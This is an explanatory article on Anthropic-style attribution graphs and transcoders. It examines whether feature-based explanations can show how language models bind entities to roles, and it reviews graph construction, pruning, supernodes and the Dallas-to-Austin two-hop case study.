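# Attribution graphs on multi-hop and relational prompts as a test of feature-based explanation

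## What the binding objection says and what would answer it

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes from a particular prompt to the next word of its output. Two papers from the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in its present form in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. Most of the nodes are features, which are learned units that stand in for parts of the model's internal activity. A feature often responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas, rhyming words, or a capital city as the next thing to say.

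The binding objection to feature-based explanation predates attribution graphs. The objection is that a list of the concepts active in a model leaves out how they fit together, such as who did what to whom or which property belongs to which object. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the task of keeping such things together "binding". One reply is that the missing structure lies in how features act on one another, which is what an attribution graph traces.

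### Inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, and each layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a single position, while attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer contains many heads. Each head has a QK circuit, which determines which position the head takes information from, and an OV circuit, which determines what information it moves. This matters for binding because a model can relate a name at the start of a sentence to a name at the end only if attention brings them together.

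Single neurons are a poor guide to what a model represents, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers put this down partly to superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to smear each concept across many of them. The usual remedy treats a concept as a direction in the vector space. On this picture the vector x at some position is a weighted sum of feature directions,

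x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where nearly all the weights are zero at any one time and the directions are close to perpendicular. Those two conditions make it possible to recover a weight approximately by taking the inner product of x with the matching direction, even when there are more directions than dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activity from a few active units, find such directions automatically and in very large numbers.

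### Alice, Bob and the unordered list

A list of the concepts active in "Alice loves Bob" would contain Alice, Bob and loving, and so would the list for "Bob loves Alice". Adding the three feature directions also gives the same vector for both sentences, because order does not affect a sum.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the problem to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1961. In their example, a network has units for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple beside a green pear activates all four units, exactly as a green apple beside a red pear would. This is called the superposition catastrophe (a different use of "superposition" from the one above). They argue that a solution has to keep the features of one object from interfering with those of another, whatever the objects are, because a system that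 understands scenes must handle combinations it has never encountered.

Greff and his co-authors argued that neural networks could not bind information flexibly, and that this caused much of their poor generalisation. Language models can now answer simple questions about who lives where, so the issue has shifted somewhat, to how they do it and whether a feature-based explanation can show this. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes what a model does from how it represents things. In *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues complain that research has concentrated on whether one can decode and reuse individual features, and has neglected how features combine into objects. An explanation could therefore identify a model's features without explaining how the model binds them.

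The unordered list is a slight oversimplification. In a transformer, each feature is active at some position, so a list that records positions would tell the two sentences apart. But position doesn't determine role, since "Bob is loved by Alice" puts Bob first and means the same as "Alice loves Bob". Before it answers, the model has to turn the order of the words into an assignment of roles, and according to the objection, a list of features leaves this step out.

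### What Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the fullest statement of the objection in the terms of present-day interpretability, in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. They claim that finding features, however successful, is incomplete without an account of relational composition, which is how, or whether, networks combine feature vectors to represent relationships. In their example, a plain sum of vectors cannot distinguish a duck perched on a capybara from a capybara perched on a duck. They then review mechanisms that researchers have proposed over several decades and consider how each would affect the search for features. They call their arguments conjectural, and most of the arguments concern idealised settings, so the survey is best read as a catalogue of ways the search for features could go wrong.

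The simplest mechanism is additive matrix binding. A matrix turns one vector into another, so one can fix a matrix A for the lover and a matrix B for the loved, and represent the pair (x, y) as

r = Ax + By.

Swapping Alice and Bob now gives a different vector. If A and B are random rotations, the transformed directions remain nearly perpendicular, and one can check whether Alice is the lover by taking the inner product of r with A times the Alice direction. Noise increases because the same space now holds twice as many directions. Transformers seem well suited to this, because an attention head multiplies whatever it moves by its own matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the match is loose, because real networks have nonlinearities, each head's matrix has low rank and so preserves only part of what it moves, and nothing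 guarantees that different heads' matrices are far enough apart.

If a model does work like this, a sparse autoencoder trained on vectors of the form x + Ay, with m underlying concepts, will probably find 2m features, with each concept appearing once plainly and once as transformed by A. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. They call one possible result a predict/control discrepancy, in which a direction that predicts a behavior well does little to control it. For example, if a layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, toxic content has two directions, one for "this word is toxic" and one for "the previous word was toxic". A classifier trained on the final word of each prompt, typically a harmless function word, will learn the second direction and predict toxic continuations well. But subtracting that direction to make the model less toxic may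 accomplish little if the next word depends mostly on whether the current word is toxic.

With echo features, the list does distinguish "Alice loves Bob" from "Bob loves Alice", because Alice-as-lover and Alice-as-loved are separate entries. But the list no longer shows that the two entries concern the same Alice, or that the step from one to the other also relates the two Bob entries.

Other proposals encode the relation across tokens. In BERT, an older language model, the squared distance between two suitably transformed word vectors approximates how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. One explanation is that the difference between the vectors encodes the relation between the words. A tool that examines one position at a time would miss this, so the survey suggests training on differences between tokens. A model might also use pointers, where the vector for one item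 carries the position of another, or shared identifiers, as a database does. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, reported such identifiers in two families of language models, though *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) has since found that models retrieve bound items by a mixture of three mechanisms. Identifiers are difficult for feature-finding methods because each one only has to differ from the others in the same text, so it may be effectively random from one prompt to the next and stand for nothing a researcher could label.

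The last family is called vector symbolic architecture. Its basic operation is the outer product, a table that multiplies every entry of x by every entry of y. Anyone who has the table and knows y can recover x with one multiplication. The table is far too big to fit in the original space, and much of the literature consists of ways to compress it. With this operation, m concepts can produce up to m² potential features, one for each ordered pair. Some combinations will be too rare for any training run to find. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to have a feature while "inspiring architecture" is not. The survey calls these unfound features dark matter. It also notes that an Anthropic feature catalogue from 2023 had no general feature for English prepositions but had one for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of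 poetry, which is roughly what one would expect of combined features.

It is doubtful that real networks bind in this way. Wattenberg and Viégas cite largely negative results for CLIP, a model that links images with text, and some positive signs in an older type of network. *Attention as Binding* (2025) is more favorable to the idea and treats the rotations that many transformers use to encode position as closely related to the permutations used in vector symbolic schemes. That argument is based on the architecture, and a trained model might not use everything its architecture permits.

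*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (ICML 2026) bears directly on the survey's worry. It examines a two-layer transformer, without MLP layers, that learned to look up facts of the form "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." At each fact, the first layer writes a payload and a separate address, which is very nearly the sum of an entity part and a relation part. The second layer finds the payload whose address matches the question. A linear classifier read the joint address with 100% accuracy, and altering the addresses made the model answer from the wrong fact. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the same activity well enough to preserve full accuracy on the task, but the joint address did not appear as clean individual features. This is a toy model, and one could reply that an additive address should split into an entity feature and a relation feature, so the lack of a feature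 for the pair matters little. Still, the result shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activity faithfully without making the binding visible.

### The reply from interactions

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic grant the general point, writing that after finding the building blocks, "we need to know how they interact". An attribution graph has arrows as well as nodes, and each arrow represents the direct effect of one node on another in a simplified version of the model. Suppose we give the model "Alice loves Bob. The one who is loved is" and then the same text with the names exchanged in the first sentence. The prompts contain the same concepts, so a list of those concepts could not distinguish them. But the arrows that support the answer should start from the Bob features in the first graph and from the Alice features in the second.

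Feature-based explanation can also accommodate echo features. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes attention heads as turning a feature X into a related feature such as prev(X), "the previous token was X", or say(X), which pushes the model to output X. He treats each of these as the original feature with a relation applied, and credits Wattenberg and Viégas with the motivation. If the heads that carry out these transformations can be identified, the duplicates in the catalogue can be read as a record of relations instead of clutter. Olah asks readers to treat the note as informal, like a remark at a lab meeting. The critics have moved in a similar direction. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, including both Viégas and Wattenberg, try to explain a model's attention by how features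 at one position align with features at another.

So both sides now expect to find relations in interactions. It is harder to say whether an arrow in a graph is the right sort of interaction, because a causal relation between two features does not automatically represent a relation between two things. Every arrow means that one node contributes a certain amount to another. An arrow from Dallas to Texas happens to coincide with a geographical fact. An arrow from "capital" to "say a capital" carries the same kind of number, but it coincides with no relation between things in the world.

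A defender can answer that binding doesn't require an explicit representation. If a model reliably sends Bob to the answer when the question asks who is loved, then it has bound Bob to that role in the only way that matters for its behaviour. Greff and colleagues would allow this much, since they accept that a network may leave a relation implicit in how it organises its computation. The defence therefore depends on the model doing this reliably, which one graph for one prompt cannot establish.

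How well the reply works also depends on which of the surveyed mechanisms a model uses. Additive binding suits the method best, since role-specific features could appear as nodes and the transformations between them as arrows. Rare combined features would be missing from the learned dictionary, so they would fall into the part of the activity that the features fail to reproduce. Identifiers and pointers are even harder for the method because a model would use them to determine where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs account for the information that moves between positions but not for why the model moved it.

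### Recall, chaining and binding

Discussions of relations in language models tend to run together three abilities that need different explanations.

A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" recalls an association that training stored in its weights. A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the introductory example of Lindsey and colleagues, may chain two recalls, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin. This requires an intermediate fact that isn't in the prompt, but both links are again in the weights. An unordered list of Dallas, state and capital would be enough to get to Austin, because the prompt contains only one city and brings in no second state that the model could confuse with Texas.

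Binding in the strict sense begins when the prompt sets up pairs that the model has to keep apart. Feng and Steinhardt use a two-sentence passage that says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model should answer Bangkok when asked which city Bob lives in. Its weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but Bob's link to Thailand is true only in this text, so the model must represent it in its activations while it reads. The list Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and capital leaves out that link and is equally compatible with the answer Paris. Feng and Steinhardt say that binding comes up whenever a model has to reason about two or more objects of the same kind.

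The love story about Alice and Bob also involves binding, although it has only one relation, because each person fills one of two roles, lover or loved, and could have filled the other. A rough test for any prompt is whether someone who saw only an unordered list of its concepts could work out the answer. If they could, a graph that traces the answer correctly may explain recall or chaining very well and still show nothing about binding.

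### Four checks

The four checks below are this reference's own working criteria for when a traced explanation shows binding. They draw on the binding literature, but none of the works above proposes them as a set.

When the roles are swapped, as in the duck and capybara example, both graphs should contain the same features for Alice and Bob, but the connections between them should differ. This test works only when the swap changes the correct answer, so it can be used for subtraction but not for addition, where swapping the two terms leaves the total unchanged.

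The explanation should also work for new fillers. If Carol and Dave replace Alice and Bob, the roles and connections should stay the same and only the names should change. Greff and colleagues likewise require relations to be independent of the objects in them. Without this requirement, a model with one memorised feature for every ordered pair of names would easily pass the swap check, and its graph would describe a lookup table. Echo features make the requirement harder to check, since each name may have a separate feature for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking in that case for a single linear transformation that pairs up many of the duplicates.

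A prompt tests binding only if it contains at least two pairs that the model must keep apart. Suppose a model answers every question about who is loved with whichever name appeared last before the question. It would be right on "Alice loves Bob," "Bob loves Alice" and "Carol loves Dave," and its graphs would look tidy each time. But given "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves Dave" and asked whom Alice loves, it would say Dave. A prompt with a red apple and a green pear tests the same ability.

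Finally, interventions in the original model should confirm the account, because attribution graphs describe a stand-in for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues regard them as sources of hypotheses. If overwriting Bob with Dave inside the model changes the answer, that shows only that the filler matters. To test binding, an experimenter has to leave every filler in place and change only which one goes with which role. Feng and Steinhardt made this kind of change when they swapped the identifiers of two attributes inside a language model, and the model's answers swapped too.

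## How an attribution graph is built from transcoder features

Whether a graph can pass these checks depends on what its arrows stand for, which depends on how the graph is built. Ameisen and colleagues first train a large set of features for a model. They then rewrite the model's computation on a single prompt in terms of these features, measure how strongly each part of the rewritten computation affects later parts, and discard parts that have little influence on the output. They worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model called 18L.

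### Training the transcoder

The features come from a transcoder, a network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each feature detects one direction in the input and adds another to the output. Sparse autoencoder features would be less convenient because they describe the model's activity at only one point. Tracing how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it would still require working through the MLP's neurons.

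In a per-layer transcoder, each feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ for some token, the feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)).

Each row of the encoder matrix E(ℓ) is a direction, and the multiplication measures how far the residual stream points along it. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero, so most features are off at any given token. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

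ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

D(k→ℓ) is a decoder matrix, and its columns are the vectors that features at layer k write into the output of layer ℓ. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise the sum of two losses. With y(ℓ) as the true MLP output, these are

L_MSE = Σℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ)).

L_MSE penalises poor predictions and L_sparsity penalises the use of many features. In the sparsity loss, ‖Dᵢ(ℓ)‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty approximates a count of the active features.

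The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%, so it still missed a fair amount of what Haiku's MLPs do.

### Rewriting the model for one prompt

Replacing the model's MLP outputs with the features' predictions gives a replacement model. It often predicts the wrong token, because errors in early layers disturb the inputs of later ones. The best replacement model's top prediction matched 18L's on half of a varied set of prompts, for which 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

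To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the gap between each MLP output and the transcoders' prediction of it, at every layer and token position. They add these gaps to the replacement model as constant error terms. They also hold constant the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each position, and the normalisation denominators, which the model uses to rescale vectors before processing them.

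With the error terms included, the local replacement model matches the original model exactly on this prompt. This match is not evidence for the features, because the error terms would produce it even if the features were random. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

Fixing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators makes effects linear. In an ordinary transformer, a larger vector at one position can change where later heads attend, and normalisation rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector. With the patterns and denominators held constant, an attention head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds them in fixed proportions, and normalisation divides by a known number. Features also replace the MLPs and their nonlinearity, so the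 only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. A feature's pre-activation, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold, is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has nodes for active features, input tokens, errors and candidate outputs. Each feature node represents one feature at one token position, so an Alice feature that is active at the first and ninth tokens gets two nodes, which can have different connections. An attribution graph therefore contains more information than an unordered set of concepts, but a token's position doesn't determine its role. In "Bob is loved by Alice", Alice comes last but is the one who loves.

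The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the amount by which one unit of that activation raises the target's pre-activation. Only direct effects count. If s influences t by way of another feature, the graph shows a path of two edges. Written out, the weight is

w(s→t) = Σℓ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ.

Here dₛ(ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, eₜ is the direction that t detects, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The matrix J(ℓ) adds up all the linear routes from the source's output at layer ℓ to the target's input. A route that stays at the same position leaves the vector unchanged. A route through an attention head multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions.

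Every edge between different positions is therefore an OV effect scaled by a fixed attention weight. The graph does not include the QK circuit, which determines that weight.

Adding the edges into a target gives its pre-activation:

h(t) = Σₛ A(s→t).

Input tokens and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so the weight of an edge from one of them is the dot product of its vector, passed through J, with eₜ. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that a single backward pass from a target yields the exact direct effects of all earlier nodes on it. Computing a graph therefore takes roughly one backward pass for each active feature.

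The part of w that travels along the residual stream at a single position stays the same from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a virtual weight. Virtual weights are of limited use for studying binding without separate prompts, because a link between two words has to cross positions and so depends on attention. They are also subject to interference, which means that features that never occur together can have large weights between them because millions of features share the same space.

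### A small example

Suppose a toy model reads the two tokens "France capital" and outputs "Paris". It has a France feature at the first position, and a "say Paris" feature and one error node at the second. The numbers below are invented.

| Source | Target | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" token | France feature | – | 2.0 |
| France feature | "say Paris" feature | 2.0 × 1.0 | 2.0 |
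| "capital" token | "say Paris" feature | – | 1.0 |
| Error node | "say Paris" feature | – | −0.5 |
| "say Paris" feature | Output "Paris" | 2.5 × 1.6 | 4.0 |
| France feature | Output "Paris" | 2.0 × 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error node | Output "Paris" | – | 0.5 |

The France feature has a single incoming edge of 2.0. If its threshold is 0.5, the feature is active at 2.0. Its signal reaches the second position through an attention head. If the attention weight is 0.8 and the OV matrix turns one unit of France into 1.25 units of what "say Paris" detects, the weight between the two features is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0, and the edge is 2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0.

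The pre-activation of "say Paris" is 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. This is above the threshold of 2.0, so the feature is active with a value of 2.5. The model's score (or logit) for "Paris" is then 4.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.0. The error node contributes to both sums, but nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

If we remove only the France feature, the pre-activation of "say Paris" drops to 0.5. This is below the threshold, so "say Paris" switches off and the output falls to 0.5, a loss of 4.5. Someone who treated the edges as a complete set of rules would have predicted a loss of 3.7, with 0.5 from the direct edge and 2.0 × 1.6 through "say Paris". The edges add up exactly on the original prompt, but they don't show how close each feature is to its threshold.

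The threshold also makes the toy model combine its two inputs. Without "capital", the pre-activation would be 1.5, which is again too low, so "say Paris" requires both. But the threshold applies only to the total, so any other pair of sources contributing 2.0 and 1.0 would have had the same effect. The graph has no arrow from France to "capital", and nothing in the sum represents the relation "capital of".

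This limits how well one step can handle binding. Suppose a feature should be active for the pairs Alice–Bob and Carol–Dave, but not for Alice–Dave or Carol–Bob, and each name contributes a fixed amount in its position. The two wanted pairs have the same combined total as the two unwanted pairs, because they involve the same four names. If both wanted pairs exceed the threshold, at least one unwanted pair must too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and derive it for features that respond to sums of numbers. A model can get around it by using intermediate features, or by changing its attention between prompts so that a name no longer contributes a fixed amount. A graph could show the intermediate features, but the change in attention would already be built into its edge weights.

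### Pruning the graph

Graphs for real prompts are much larger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and most of them hardly matter. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, then

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

gives the combined strength of all paths, of any length, between each pair of nodes. A node's influence is the strength of its paths to the output. If the graph includes several candidate outputs, each counts in proportion to its probability.

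In the toy model, the France feature accounts for 0.10 of the output directly and 0.57 × 0.80 = 0.46 through "say Paris", for a total of 0.56. The "capital" token scores 0.23 and the error node 0.21. Because the scores use absolute values, a node can score high even if it pushes in opposite directions along different paths, as the error node does here.

By default, the procedure keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in five hundred. Lowering the node threshold makes the graph easier to read but removes detail. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default left 55, and 70% left 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important input the graph still accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58.

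Pruning could mislead someone who is looking for binding. If a passage puts Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the France features may have very little influence on the answer to a question about Bob. Pruning would then remove them and leave a path from Bob to Bangkok, and the graph would not show that the model had two pairs to keep apart. Anyone applying the checks above should look at the unpruned graph too.

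### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge related ones into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features affect the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode.

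The researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. They group them by the contexts they respond to, the outputs they promote or their connections, depending on the claim the researchers want to illustrate. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They also included features that only partly fit. Their supernode for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

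The strength of an arrow between two supernodes is a weighted average over the nodes in the target supernode. The value averaged for each node is the sum of its normalised inputs from the source supernode, and nodes that get more of their input from outside their own supernode get more weight. Features within each supernode can therefore differ a good deal even when the arrow is strong.

Grouping features by hand matters more for binding than for most questions. A supernode can contain features from several positions, so putting every Alice node into one "Alice" supernode may merge Alice-as-lover with Alice-as-loved and erase the distinction at issue. Leaving features ungrouped is also a problem, because the same features may not recur across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them; each "say during"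 feature responded to only some. The check with new fillers may therefore require someone to decide that two different sets of features play the same role.

Hanna and colleagues say that creating supernodes is still highly manual. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers a pipeline that groups features automatically based on how they activate across prompts. As a control, it intervenes on random sets of features from outside the supernodes, with the same number of features in each layer. This tests whether the groupings capture more than the number of features and their layers. It wouldn't test whether a group preserves roles, since a group that merged the two Alices could still easily outperform a random set.

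### Testing the edges in the original model

To test a graph, researchers change a feature in the original model. They choose a range of layers, recompute the MLP outputs there as if the feature had a different activation, and then run the remaining layers. Often they flip the sign of the activation instead of setting it to zero, because setting it to zero may be too weak a change to alter the output.

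Some of the agreement follows from how the graph is built. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is the same linear quantity that the edge records, so an intervention is almost bound to confirm it. The experiment mainly tests indirect effects, that is, whether suppressing A, which must weaken B, also weakens C and the output as the graph predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns from the unaltered run during these interventions. If the model binds Bob to his role through its attention patterns, these interventions can't reveal it, because the patterns stay the same however much the features change.

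### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

The choice of transcoder affects how many steps a graph contains. Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on 18L with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a path of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapses them into features at layer 1. The average path from an input token to the output is 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

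Such chains may arise because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so earlier information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers keep amplifying it. A CLT can represent all this amplification with one feature that writes to many layers. This makes the graph easier to read and also protects against broken chains. If a per-layer dictionary lacks one Copenhagen feature in the middle of a chain, the trail back to the input ends there.

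In the per-layer graph, however, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which sets off a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the original model to the extent that the model works this way. They can't tell from the two graphs whether it does, because the per-layer transcoder also only stands in for the model.

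The sparsity loss is a reason to doubt that the CLT matches the original model's computation. Suppose a feature writes vectors of length 1 to four layers. Concatenated, they form a vector of length √4 = 2, so the penalty is less than half that for four separate features that each write to one layer with the same activation. Training therefore favours using one early feature in place of several later ones, even when the original model computes something new in between.

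*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones and still reproduced the model's behaviour. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models that the two types of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. A short path in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model took a short path. To test whether a model uses an intermediate fact or relation, it makes sense to build a graph with each type of transcoder.

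### Open tools and models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs for many open models using circuit-tracer, an open-source library. Anthropic released the library, which participants in its Fellows programme developed with Decode Research. The website Neuronpedia provides a browser version. As Hanna and colleagues describe it, the library computes a graph from a single prompt and a ready-made set of transcoders, then lets the user prune the graph, group its nodes by hand and intervene on features.

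The early releases have since gained a good deal. Version 0.2.0 brought support for CLTs, and Neuronpedia announced it alongside open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, reported in January that version 0.3.1 could handle any model in the widely used Transformers software library, once the user writes a short mapping for it. The harder requirement is a set of transcoders for the model. By May 2026 a fork of the project had published version 0.5.0, and the package's documentation lists these:

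| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B, in two sizes |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 14B | none listed |
| GPT-OSS | none listed | 20B |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | none listed |

The table understates what exists for Gemma 3. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used pretrained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection on the 1B model. CLTs are still scarcer than per-layer transcoders, mostly because they take more compute to train. A CLT has about as many encoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, but more decoder parameters, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features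 for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library that makes training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) more accessible. It splits the features across several processors and compresses the stored activations. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression cut the run's storage from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Their graphs still hold attention fixed, which they list as a limitation.

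One exception is an extension by the group OpenMOSS that adds nodes for attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in April 2026 that Neuronpedia could generate graphs with these nodes for Qwen3-1.7B (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

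## What the two-hop prompts show

Two-hop questions make a good first test of attribution graphs because a model can answer them correctly in two different ways. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital. Or it might have memorized the whole completion, perhaps from a similar sentence in its training data, without using Texas as an intermediate step. The answer would be the same either way, so we can't tell from it which happened.

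### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew, two routes lead to the answer. On one, Dallas features activate Texas features, which activate the "say Austin" supernode, a group of features that push the model to output "Austin". On the other, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" supernode, which promotes capital cities in general and activates "say Austin". Neither route alone would single out Austin, since Texas has many cities and there are fifty state capitals.

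The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both genuine two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning on this prompt.

The two-step route is probably better supported than the shortcut. Training encourages cross-layer transcoders, the type used here, to replace several steps with one, yet the Texas step still appeared. The shortcut might appear in the graph even if the original model always went through Texas, so it needs more support from other methods.

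The prompt is also one of the successful cases that Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They fairly describe the case studies as existence proofs, since one good graph can show that a model sometimes computes an unstated intermediate fact, but not how often it does so.

### Inhibition and constrained patching

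To test the graph, the researchers inhibited one supernode at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They had fixed the labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they couldn't redraw the groups to suit the results.

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. The model's answers also changed sensibly, to the capitals of other states when the Dallas features were inhibited and to completions that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited.

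These results are weaker confirmation than they appear, because the method guarantees some of them. The experiments use what Ameisen and colleagues call constrained patching. The experimenter picks an intervention layer. Up to that layer, the altered features write their new values into the model and nothing else can respond. After that layer, the model continues running from the altered state.

Suppose a model has 20 layers, the intervention layer is 10, and a Texas feature reads from layer 8. Inhibiting the Dallas features changes what they write into the residual stream below layer 8. Attention is fixed and no other feature has changed, so the input to the Texas feature must change by exactly the amount the graph's edges imply.

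A "say Austin" feature at layer 16 provides a real test, because the original model has computed layers 11 to 16 itself. Lindsey and colleagues name two ways the graph's prediction could fail there. Mechanisms missing from the graph could overwhelm the predicted direct effect, or the indirect effect, which goes through an intermediate feature, might not exist in the original model. They call the second problem mechanistic unfaithfulness.

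So a drop in the Texas features when Dallas is inhibited may be very little evidence, depending on where those features are relative to the intervention layer. The same is true of the finding that "say a capital" barely changed. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important validation, because the output is beyond the guaranteed region and easy to interpret. By that standard, the most important results are that the model switched to other state capitals in one experiment and stopped naming capitals in the other.

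### Swapping Texas for California

Inhibition shows only that the model needs something in the Texas supernode. To test whether that something functions as a state, in a role another state could fill, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph from a prompt that replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland". It had the same layout, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features strongly enough to have an effect, the model answered "Sacramento".

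The swap is the best single piece of evidence in the case study. The prompt still contained "Dallas", and the experimenters had not changed the "say Sacramento" features directly. If the model had only a stored link from the sentence about Dallas to the word "Austin", swapping in California should not have made it answer "Sacramento". The shortcut presumably still favoured Austin, but at the strength the experimenters used, the route through the state had more influence on the answer.

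Other replacements also worked, but those that didn't represent US states needed a larger injection before the answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the mechanism works more readily with some types of intermediate place than with others. A more deflationary reading is that a strong enough injection of any region's features will bring up that region's capital, whatever the model was doing before. The need for a larger injection is compatible with both readings.

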